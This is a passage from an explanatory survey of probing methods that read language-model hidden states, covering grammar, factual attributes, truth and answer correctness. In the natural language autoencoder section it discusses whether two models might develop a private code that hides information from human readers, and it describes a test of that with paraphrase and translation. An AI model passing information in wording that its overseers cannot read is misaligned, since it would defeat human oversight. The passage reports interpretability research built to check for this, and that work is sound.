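For BERT, the features were fastText word vectors and grammatical features, including part of speech, grammatical relation and depth in the syntax tree. Removing either group made the states harder to reconstruct, so BERT's states contain grammatical information that cannot be predicted linearly from fastText vectors. The word vectors contributed more, perhaps partly because they have 100 dimensions. In a speech model, cutting the word vectors to 25 dimensions reduced their contribution to about 57% of the original, so it is safer to compare the same features across models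 than to rank different features within one model.

The speech models also show that probes can decode information that contributes little to the hidden state. After researchers fine-tuned one model to recognise speakers, ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from its top layers fairly well. But removing the sound features hardly affected how well those layers could be reconstructed, while removing the speaker's identity left almost nothing explained.

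A feature may be important even if it accounts for little of the variation in a state. In Pythia-1B, a single direction in one attention head carried most of the signal for choosing between "is" and "are". The encoding probe measures how much of the state a feature explains, not whether the model uses it.

### Language models as readers

The most powerful readers are language models that describe a state in words. They can report properties that nobody thought to label, but they can also produce a plausible description from very little evidence. As Anthropic explains, nobody knows what a state really encodes, so the description can't be graded against a correct answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether a second model can rebuild the state from the description alone.

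Both models start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives a hidden state in place of one token's embedding and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, processes the description and converts its own final-token state into an estimate of the original. Training reduces the average squared error between the original state $h$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$, and the score is the fraction of variance explained:

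$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

Always guessing the average state $\bar h$ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text before each state, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate reconstruction then raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

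A verbaliser that ignored the state and invented its descriptions could not achieve this, because the reconstructor would get no information about the state. The two models might instead have developed a private code, in which the wording carries information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Each change lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning.

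The check applies to a description as a whole, however, and individual claims are often false. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about details. False claims were common throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. A wrong detail from the right topic can still help the reconstructor. Like a memorising probe, the verbaliser can supply such details from what it has learned instead of from the hidden state, and it has far more stored knowledge to draw on.

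A finer test is to delete one claim at a time from a description. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Researchers could establish these patterns only for claims about the text, which they can check against the text itself. They can't check claims about what a model is planning or suspects in this way, so the share of false claims may be higher or lower there.

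For those, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for independent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description of its state at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, edited related words, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into states. They then added the difference between the two states to the model's own state at the line break. When they added enough of it, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit worked only about half the time and some new lines were garbled.

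## Linguistic properties recovered from hidden states

Grammar is useful for testing probes because linguists usually know the right answer. In *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) introduced ten probing tasks for vectors that represent whole sentences. For each task, they trained a small MLP on 100,000 sentences from books and tested it on another 10,000.

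The table gives accuracy in per cent. The untrained and translation columns are for an LSTM encoder that runs over the sentence in both directions and keeps the largest value of each coordinate. The untrained encoder has random weights, and the translation encoder was trained to translate English into German.

| Task | Most common answer | Average of word vectors | Untrained | Translation | Upper bound |
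|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 79.9 | 100 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 100 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 52.3 | 84.0 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 82.2 | 84.0 |
| Two neighbouring words swapped? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 72.1 | 98.0 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 90.5 | 85.0 |
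| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.5 | 86.5 |
| One word replaced by a misfit? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 81.2 |
| Two clauses in reverse order? | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 76.2 | 85.0 |

An automatic parser supplies the labels for tense, number and tree structure. A linguist checked 200 of these labels, and the share judged correct is used as the upper bound on probe accuracy. A probe can exceed this bound by learning the parser's consistent mistakes.

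The 90.9% score for subject number is less impressive beside the 82.1% from a plain average of word vectors, which ignores word order. The average does well because the subject's number is also the more common one in 75.9% of the test sentences. The main verb's tense is the more common one in 95.2% of sentences, so the tense task hardly tests whether the vector identifies the main verb. The average scores close to chance on the tasks with swapped words, misfits and reversed clauses, which are harder to solve this way. But the untrained encoder matches the trained one at detecting misfits, and nobody knows how. In a sample that people also judged, the untrained encoder labelled 83% of the sentences as altered.

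### Word identity and word form

The translation encoder preserved much less information about which word a sentence contained than the untrained one did. Something similar happens across the layers of a transformer. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT and GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, on annotated text in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. They trained one set of probes to predict a word's lemma, or dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"), and another to predict its inflection, such as past tense or plural. They used the state at the last token of each word, so their results are about how a model represents the current word, not how it summarises a sentence.

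In the first layers, linear probes identified the lemma 80% to 100% of the time. Accuracy then fell with depth, from about 90% to 30% in DeBERTa-v3-Large and from 95% to 25% in Turkish, but only to between 60% and 80% in Russian. One would expect some decline in a GPT-type model, because its last layers prepare the next token and need less information about the current one. This can't be the whole explanation, since accuracy also fell steeply in DeBERTa, which is not a next-token predictor.

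Linear probes for inflection scored between 90% and 100% at every layer in most languages, and between 85% and 92% in Turkish, which marks many grammatical features with strings of suffixes. MLP probes did no better, so inflection seems to be linearly encoded at every layer. However, the last token of "walked" may already contain the "-ed", in which case a probe needs no context. Context matters for forms like "walk", which can be an infinitive or a present tense, but Li and Subramani did not test these separately.

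They conclude that the encoding of lemmas becomes increasingly nonlinear in later layers, because the MLP probes lost less accuracy with depth than the linear ones. The evidence for this is mixed. In one part of the paper the MLPs are more accurate overall, but in the comparison across languages the linear probes beat them on lemmas by 20 to 50 percentage points, although the gap narrows in later layers. The MLP's design may partly explain this, since it had to distinguish thousands of lemmas through only 64 hidden units. The narrowing gap fits their conclusion, but a wider MLP would be a fairer test.

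Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection and close to zero for lemmas. The low value for lemmas is expected, because a probe can learn a general pattern for plurals but can learn the label "walk" only from examples of "walk". Predicting lemmas therefore involves as much memorising as the control task.

The study also shows that a property can be easy to read from the states even if it accounts for little of their variation. In the middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, a single direction accounts for at least 90% of the variation, compared with 1,952 directions in the first layer. Yet inflection can be read as easily from the middle layers as from any others.

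### Part of speech and the order of BERT's layers

Probes for part of speech also score well on almost any model, but the control tasks showed that they may do so largely by recognising the word. Grammatical information can be very compact. *Linguistic Interpretability of Transformer-based Language Models* (López-Otal, Gracia and colleagues, 2025), a review of 160 studies, reports that Hernandez and Andreas found BERT relies on as few as three dimensions for fine distinctions between parts of speech when it makes verbs agree with subjects. The review also reports that Miaschi and Dell'Orletta found the last token of the input, rather than CLS, to be BERT's most informative position for word forms and syntax. A causal mask can't explain this result, because BERT doesn't have one.

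In 2019 Tenney, Das and Pavlick argued that BERT's layers follow the order of the classical language-processing pipeline, with information for earlier steps becoming available in lower layers than information for later ones. The pipeline, which older software used, starts with parts of speech and sentence structure, continues with names and who did what to whom, and ends with which expressions refer to the same thing.

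Later work only partly supports the pipeline account. Most of the studies that López-Otal and colleagues reviewed place syntax in BERT's middle or middle-to-upper layers. Some place it lower, but one of these tested only layers 1, 4, 8 and 12, and another warns that its method may miss information in the middle layers. Niu and colleagues dispute the account altogether and propose a different organisation.

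The order also depends on the model and the language. In mBART, a multilingual model with both an encoder and a decoder, syntax was most readable in the last two layers, perhaps because of its different training objective. In another study, Russian models needed far more layers than English and Korean ones to reach good results on word forms and syntax. The results for inflection also suggest that once a property becomes readable at a certain layer, it may remain readable in all the layers above, so the pipeline is at most an order in which information appears.

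### Sentence structure

Conneau and colleagues tried to recover only the depth of a sentence's tree, but Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tried to recover the entire tree. They used dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet work", "keys" depends on "work", "to" on "keys" and "cabinet" on "to". The distance between two words is the number of links between them. "Cabinet" is next to "work" in the text but three links away in the tree, while "keys" is only one link away.

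The structural probe is a matrix $B$ that transforms the states so that squared distances between them match distances in the tree:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)^\top \big(B(h_i-h_j)\big)$$

Here $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the states of two words. If $d_T$ is the distance in the correct tree and $|s|$ the number of words in sentence $s$, training looks for

$$\min_B \sum_s \frac{1}{|s|^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\,d_T(w_i,w_j) - d_B(h_i,h_j)^2\right|$$

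To see how vectors can encode a tree, give each link its own coordinate. A word gets a 1 for every link on the path between it and the main verb. Leaving out the second "the", the transformed states could be:

| Word | Transformed state | Links to "work" |
|---|---|---|
| work | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| keys | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 |
| The | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| to | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| cabinet | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 3 |

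The difference between "cabinet" and "work" is (1, 0, 1, 1), so their squared distance is 1 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 3, as it should be. The squared distance between "The" and "to" is 2, which is also correct.

Ordinary distances can't match these link counts. "The", "to" and "work" are each one link from "keys" and two links from one another. For two of these words to be 2 apart when both are 1 from "keys", they must lie on opposite sides of it, and three words can't all be opposite one another. With squared distances, their directions from "keys" only have to be at right angles to one another. Hewitt and Manning report only that squared distances worked better in practice.

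To turn the predicted distances into a tree, they connected all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. They trained a second probe to make each state's squared length, $\lVert Bh_i \rVert^2$, match the word's depth in the tree. The depths identify the root and the direction of each link. The last column of the example shows the squared lengths. The results are for newspaper sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed text.

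| States or baseline | Links recovered | Root identified |
|---|---|---|
| Each word linked to the next | 48.9% | 2.9% |
| ELMo word vectors, no context | 26.8% | 54.3% |
| The same vectors through an untrained LSTM | 59.8% | 64.4% |
| ELMo, first LSTM layer | 77.0% | 86.5% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 of 24 | 82.5% | 89.4% |

The gap of almost 23 points between BERT and the untrained network is the best evidence that training produced the structure. The probe also needed few dimensions, since reducing the transformed states to between 64 and 128 did not lower accuracy.

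Some researchers attribute apparent syntax in such models partly to word order. López-Otal and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues' finding that models trained on text with shuffled words still do well on many later tasks, which is a reason not to assume that a model needs syntax for those tasks. The finding doesn't explain the structural probe's results, because linking neighbouring words recovers less than half of the syntax tree.

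The structural probe uses the states of all the words in a sentence, and BERT computes each of them from the whole sentence. In a GPT-type model, each state depends only on the text up to that token, so when "keys" comes before "work", only the state at "work" or a later token can encode the link between them. Eisape and colleagues therefore probed such models in 2022 for the partial structure of the sentence so far.

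### Grammaticality

Whether a sentence is grammatical depends on all of its words, so the last token's state is a natural place to probe for grammaticality. Separating grammaticality from probability is harder. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is ungrammatical, but people often make this mistake, while a grammatical sentence with an unusual meaning can be very improbable. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the final-token state indicates grammaticality better than the model's own probabilities do.

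Researchers took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and damaged a copy of each by inserting one to five random words, deleting one to five words, or shuffling five neighbouring ones. They trained a linear probe to distinguish the originals from the damaged copies using the hidden state at the last token, usually a punctuation mark. They chose the layer and the regularisation penalty using sentences of the same kind, then tested the probe on examples that linguists had written or collected.

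BLiMP consists of minimally different sentence pairs, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". CoLA contains individually labelled sentences, and SyntaxGym tests particular constructions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the table compares the probe with the average log-probability per token. Ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Test | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, pairs in the right order | 78% | 84–85% |
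| BLiMP, AUROC | 0.60–0.61 | 0.76 |
| CoLA, AUROC | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym, AUROC | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |

The probe's advantage over probability is larger when the test compares unrelated sentences, because probability then also reflects how common the words and the meaning are. On BLiMP's pairs for subject-verb agreement, the probe was right 94% of the time and probability 82%, although none of the three kinds of damage targeted agreement. Probability was better on some constructions, including ellipsis (86% against 78%), where a sentence leaves out words that the reader can supply.

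The probe could still be measuring probability indirectly. Wang and colleagues tested this with pairs of grammatical sentences in which one was less plausible, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe was worse than probability at identifying the more plausible sentence. Across six models and three English tests, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and probability was between 0.09 and 0.47.

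The last token's state contains information about the sentence's probability, since a regression on it predicted the sentence's average log-probability with an $R^2$ of 0.51 to 0.68. But giving the probe that log-probability as an extra input did not consistently improve its performance, so the probe seems to use information that is partly separate from probability.

The English-trained probe also transferred to other languages. For Gemma-2-9B, it raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.83 in Swedish, from 0.56 to 0.70 in Italian, from 0.47 to 0.65 in Russian and from 0.59 to 0.70 in Japanese. On Dutch minimal pairs, however, probability was more accurate than the probe in all four models tested. Probes trained on other languages transferred less well, perhaps because English dominates the models' training data.

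It is not obvious why a model should record grammaticality at the end of a sentence. One possible reason is that a text with one error is more likely to contain others, so recording the error would help the model predict what follows, but these experiments don't test this. The probe's SyntaxGym scores also show that it is far from reliable at judging grammar.

### Who did what to whom

From the hidden state at the full stop of "the actor will see the chef.", linear probes can recover who sees whom, information that a list of the words does not give. Zhang and McCoy found this in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, where they also tested a theory of how the state combines each word with its role.

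In a tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in the 1980s, each word (the filler) has a vector $f$ and each role, such as subject or object, has a vector $r$. The representation multiplies them to form a matrix and adds up the pairs. A further matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ convert the result to a hidden state:

$$E = \sum_i f_i r_i^\top, \qquad h = W\,\mathrm{vec}(E) + b$$

where $\mathrm{vec}$ lists the entries of $E$ as one long vector. Suppose "actor" is (1, 0) and "chef" is (0, 1), and that the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the sentence and its reversal give

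$$E_{\text{actor sees chef}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad E_{\text{chef sees actor}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Adding the word vectors without roles would give (1, 1) in both cases. Multiplying the first matrix by the subject vector gives (1, 0), which is "actor", and multiplying the second by the same vector gives (0, 1), which is "chef".

If hidden states have this form, one can calculate a probe for each role instead of training it. The calculation approximately reverses $W$, multiplies by a vector $u_j$ that picks out role $j$, and compares the result with the vectors of all the words. Every step is linear, so together they make a single linear probe:

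$$W_{\text{probe}} = F\,(u_j^\top \otimes I)\,W^{+}, \qquad b_{\text{probe}} = -W_{\text{probe}}\,b$$

Here $F$ contains the word vectors, $I$ is the identity matrix, $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product and $W^+$ is the approximate inverse of $W$. These probes don't need separate training for each role, but they still depend on labelled data, because the researchers fitted the word vectors, role vectors and $W$ to 23,717 sentences with known subjects, verbs and objects.

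In the three language models studied, the calculated probes largely matched the trained ones on full-stop states. In the embedding model EmbeddingGemma, the trained probe identified the subject 99.8% of the time and the calculated probe 100%, compared with 1.3% for guessing among 77 occupations. In ModernBERT, another embedding model, the trained probe scored 99.3% and the calculated probe 89.6%.

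The calculated probes for subject and object share the same word vectors. Their success suggests that a model represents "actor" similarly in both roles, which separately trained probes could not show. In a test on embedding models, the researchers left seven nouns out of the subject position in training and seven others out of the object position. The formula still explained 95% of the variation in sentences with these new combinations, compared with 97% for familiar ones, so it evidently captures more than a list of word-role pairs. However, it could be capturing word position instead of role, and only a mix of active and passive sentences would distinguish the two.

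The same study shows that a linear probe can fail to recover information that a hidden state contains. A GRU learned to reverse sequences of six numbers without error, so its state must have contained all six. Yet a trained linear probe recovered the first number only 58.7% of the time. When a state built from the role-filler formula replaced the GRU's own, the network still produced 99.96% of the sequences correctly.

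### Languages and properties with little evidence

The review by López-Otal and colleagues covers 160 studies published from 2018 to October 2024, and the evidence is uneven across languages. English is included in 145 of the studies, and 103 examine only English. German appears in 21, French and Russian in 20 each, and Hindi in six. Yoruba, Telugu, Tagalog and Nepali appear in one each.

The studies cover linguistic properties just as unevenly. Syntax appears in 113 studies, word and sentence meaning in 82, and word form in 38. Only six deal with discourse, or how sentences connect to form a text, and one touches on pragmatics, which includes what speakers imply without saying it. Even within syntax, the review mentions inconclusive results for agreement with rare verb forms and for reflexive pronouns such as "themselves".

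These counts depend on how the reviewers chose their studies. They searched for papers in English, dropped those with fewer than three citations and kept the highest-ranked results for each year. These choices probably favour popular languages and models.

For final-token states, the largest gap in the studies is in which models they cover. BERT and its single-language variants appear in 122 of the studies and GPT-2 in 13, while none examines Llama. Li and Subramani have since probed newer GPT-type models in several languages, but they probed the state at each word rather than only at the final token. The grammaticality probes are among the few tests outside English of what GPT-type models encode at the end of a sentence.

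## Facts, truth and correctness recovered from hidden states

A reader can work out a sentence's grammar from the sentence alone, but not whether it is true. If a probe correctly classifies "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." as false, it is probably using a fact the model learned in training. Alternatively, the wording may give the answer away, or the probe may have learned the fact from its own labels.

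Research on facts in hidden states has three different targets, which people often confuse:

| Target | Example | Labels | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute of a named thing | The latitude of the Eiffel Tower | Values from a database | Last token of the name |
| Truth of a statement in the prompt | "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." | True or false | Last token of the statement |
| Correctness of the model's own answer | The model answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is | Grades for this model's answers | Tokens of the answer, or the last token of question and answer |

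Labels for attributes and for truth are the same for every model. Correctness labels depend on the model, so researchers have to run each new model, collect its answers and grade them. A correctness probe can succeed without any information about the right answer. If the hidden state encodes that a question is about something obscure, the probe can predict that the model will get it wrong.

### Places and dates

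In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) probed for numerical attributes. They ran tens of thousands of names through Llama 2 models and recorded the state at the last token of each name. They used ridge regression to predict latitude and longitude for places, the year of death for historical figures, and the date of release or publication for creative works and news headlines. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. MLP probes did hardly any better than linear ones.

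Asking for the location before giving the name made little difference to accuracy, which fits the finding that facts about a subject collect at the last token of its name regardless of the prompt. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it. For headlines, adding a full stop and probing there worked better than probing the last word.

A linear probe could produce a good map even if the model had no map. Suppose the state only marks which country a place is in. The probe can learn each country's average latitude as the weight for that mark, and it will then put every city at the centre of its country. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one whole country at a time during training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so guessing gives 0.5. In the 70-billion-parameter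 model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 for places in the left-out countries. The probe put these countries in roughly the right direction from the others but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them to latitude and longitude. They acknowledge that a hierarchy of regional marks could give the same result.

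For New York City, leaving out a borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, not far from the error expected from guessing. In the world dataset, leaving out a whole type of entity, such as natural landmarks, raised the error less, from 0.113 to 0.147.

Names also give clues through their spelling. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted the same coordinates and dates from short letter sequences in the names, without any language model. The resulting $R^2$ is a floor, and what matters is how far the probe gets from the floor towards a perfect score:

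$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{1 - R^2_{\text{floor}}}$$

| Dataset | Floor from spelling | Probe, Llama 2 7B | Probe, Llama 2 70B | $U$, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
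| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.54 |

Spelling explains much of the raw score for world places, but the probe still recovers most of what spelling leaves unexplained. For New York City, the probe on the larger model scores within the margin of error of the spelling floor, so the result isn't evidence that the model has a map of the city. A better method of predicting from spelling would raise all the floors.

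Garg applied the same test to probes that Chen and colleagues had trained in 2024 to recover a user's age, gender, education and social status from a conversation. The probes were 94% to 98% accurate, but a classifier that used only the words of the conversation scored 92% to 98%. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so accuracy on them can't show whether the model represents the attributes.

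Attributes can be easier to get from the hidden state than from the model's text. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model trained on hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. But some relations are hard to find. According to Lee and colleagues, researchers have found a linear direction for political leaning in three 7-billion-parameter models, but a search in Llama 2 7B found none for the relation between a whole and its parts.

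### Whether a statement is true

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained an MLP with three hidden layers to classify statements as true or false. Its input was the hidden state at the statement's final token, according to a later reimplementation in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025). They tried five layers of OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B, from the middle to the last. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) explains that they trained each classifier on five topics and tested it on a sixth, so it could not succeed by memorising facts about the test topic. A review, *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), gives the classifier's accuracy as 71%, compared with 53% when the model was shown five examples and asked whether the statement was true.

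In this experiment, the model processes a statement that someone else supplied, and the probe predicts whether that statement is true. Despite the paper's title, the experiment doesn't detect the model lying.

Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced a way to train a probe without labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each yes-or-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", exactly one of which must be right. Before training the probe, they subtract the average "Yes" state from all the "Yes" states and the average "No" state from all the "No" states, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. They also rescale both sets.

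A linear probe then gives each text a probability of being true, $p_i^+$ for "Yes" and $p_i^-$ for "No". Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\left(p_i^+ - (1 - p_i^-)\right)^2 + \min\left(p_i^+,\, p_i^-\right)^2\right]$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. It would be zero for a probe that always output 0.5, so the second term encourages confident outputs by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$, while with 0.5 and 0.5 it is $0 + 0.5^2 = 0.25$.

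To answer a question, the researchers average the two estimates:

$$\tilde p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(p_i^+ + (1 - p_i^-)\right)$$

Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so the method finds a direction but not which end of it means "true". Someone still has to decide that, for instance with a few labelled examples. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the method was on average 4 percentage points more accurate than asking the model directly. But nothing in the loss is specific to truth, so any other property that one text in each pair has and the other lacks would satisfy it equally well.

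Marks and Tegmark used labelled statements and applied their difference-of-means probe to the state at each statement's closing full stop. They mainly tested whether a direction found on one kind of statement also worked on another. The statements were simple and unambiguous, such as comparisons of two numbers or claims about which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means.

Garg's recheck shows why probes need testing on another kind of statement. A classifier that used only the wording got 97% to 99% of the number comparisons right, so a probe trained and tested on those statements reveals little about the model. When trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish translations, the wording classifier got only 49% right, while the published probes reached 97%. After training on statements about cities and their negations, the probes scored 96% to 99% on negated translations,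 where the wording classifier again did no better than guessing.

The negations rule out another shortcut, which is to detect only whether two names match. A probe that did this would get negated statements such as "Paris is not in Japan" wrong, because the statement is true but the names don't match.

### Hidden knowledge

In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier to predict whether a model's own answer is correct. The classifier uses the hidden states at the exact answer tokens. In a reply like "The tower is in Paris, a city on the Seine", these are the tokens of "Paris", not those at the end of the reply. The classifier detected errors better than existing methods.

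Such a classifier may only detect that the model is uncertain. It can flag "Rome" as a probable mistake without the state containing anything that favours "Paris". Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore compare different answers to the same question. For a question $q$, let $\Omega$ be the set of all pairs of a correct answer $a$ and a plausible wrong answer $\tilde a$, and let $S$ be a method of scoring answers. The model's knowledge according to $S$ is the share of pairs in the right order:

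$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde a)\in\Omega}\mathbf{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\right]$$

$K$ is similar to AUROC, but is calculated separately for each question. An external score can use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score can use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

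They tested three external scores:

- the probability that the model produces the answer
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length
- the probability that the model calls the answer correct when shown it and asked

The internal score came from a linear probe on the state after the question and answer.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Among Gemma 2 9B's candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" were correct and four others were wrong, which gives eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The probe ranked the correct answer higher in all eight pairs, compared with five for asking the model, three for the answer's probability and two for the length-adjusted probability.

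The full experiment used about 1,700 questions per model on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and had another language model grade them. The probe gave a higher $K$ than the best external score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, with 14% for Llama-3-8B, 48% for Mistral-7B and 57% for Gemma 2 9B. In a smaller test on Qwen3-32B, it was 12.5%.

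For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 of the model's answers were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the candidates by hand. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one. A probe that only recovered how likely the model was to give each answer could not do this. Some of these cases could be luck, since a random ranking of five candidates puts the right one first a fifth of the time.

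The probe probably did not learn the facts from its training labels, because no person, company or work appeared in both the training and test questions. On a balanced test, the probe scored 64%, while classifiers trained on the words or the averaged token embeddings scored about 50%.

The existence of the gap in these experiments is more certain than its size. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external score, but the researchers tried only three. The probe was also trained on 2,000 labelled questions, while the external scores had no training. On the other hand, a better internal score might widen the gap.

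Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only slightly, to 23.7%, from 21.2% when taking the model's most likely token at each step. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the missing correct answers had been added to the candidates.

### A direction from fifty examples

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, reported a much larger advantage with far fewer labels. They took 50 multiple-choice questions, added each candidate answer to its question in turn, and recorded the state at the final token. Let $h(Q,A)$ be that state, rescaled to length 1. For each question they subtracted the average state for the wrong answers $w_1,\dots,w_K$ from the state for the correct answer $A^+$:

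$$d = h(Q,A^+) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(Q,w_k)$$

The correctness direction is the average of $d$ over the 50 questions. The answer chosen for a new question was the one whose state had the largest component along this direction.

A more obvious choice is to subtract the state for the question with no answer, $h(Q,\varnothing)$. The table compares both methods on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Most have four options, so random guessing gets about 25% right.

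| Model | Probability of the answer | Contrast with no answer | Contrast with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.0% | 26.1% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 41.0% | 35.1% | 61.1% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 44.4% | 27.6% | 66.5% |

Adding any answer to a question, right or wrong, changes the hidden state in much the same way. The contrast between a correct answer and no answer mostly captures this shared change rather than correctness, even though its direction is more consistent across questions than the contrast with wrong answers. Candidate answers probably also differ along this direction for irrelevant reasons, such as length and wording, which would obscure the small effect of correctness. Subtracting the states for wrong answers instead removes the shared change and leaves what distinguishes a correct answer.

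Using 100 examples instead of 50 didn't help, and logistic regression on the same examples came within 2.1 percentage points. The best layers were between 56% and 70% of the way through the five models tested. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a direction computed from 50 of its questions scored 72% to 81%, compared with 29% to 40% for answer probability. Correct answers to such questions may be more cautiously worded, so a direction could separate them from incorrect ones by wording alone, without reflecting knowledge of the facts.

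Armstrong and colleagues originally concluded that models contain more information about correctness than their output reflects. They later revised the paper, reversed its emphasis and retitled it *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*. The figures above come from the earlier version, which already gave two reasons to doubt its conclusion. First, its main baseline was the probability of each answer's wording, which is a weak test of what a model can express. In *Inside-Out*, asking the model whether an answer was correct worked better than this kind of baseline in every setting. Second, the method failed when the model wrote its own answers. On TriviaQA, using it to choose among five generated answers gave 35.3% accuracy, slightly below the 36.0% for the model's default answer, although a perfect choice would have reached 46.7%. The successful tests used answers supplied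 by the benchmark, so they were closer to judging a statement in the prompt than to detecting the model's own mistakes.

### What the hidden state adds to the output

Other recent studies measure how much a correctness probe adds to what can be learned from the model's output alone. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 60.3% of the probe's signal across 14 models. The remaining signal depended on the model's architecture and training.

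*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) added hidden states to a detector that already used information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, this raised AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task where errors were identifiers missing from a fixed database, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, respectively. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen on that task, leaving almost no room for improvement.

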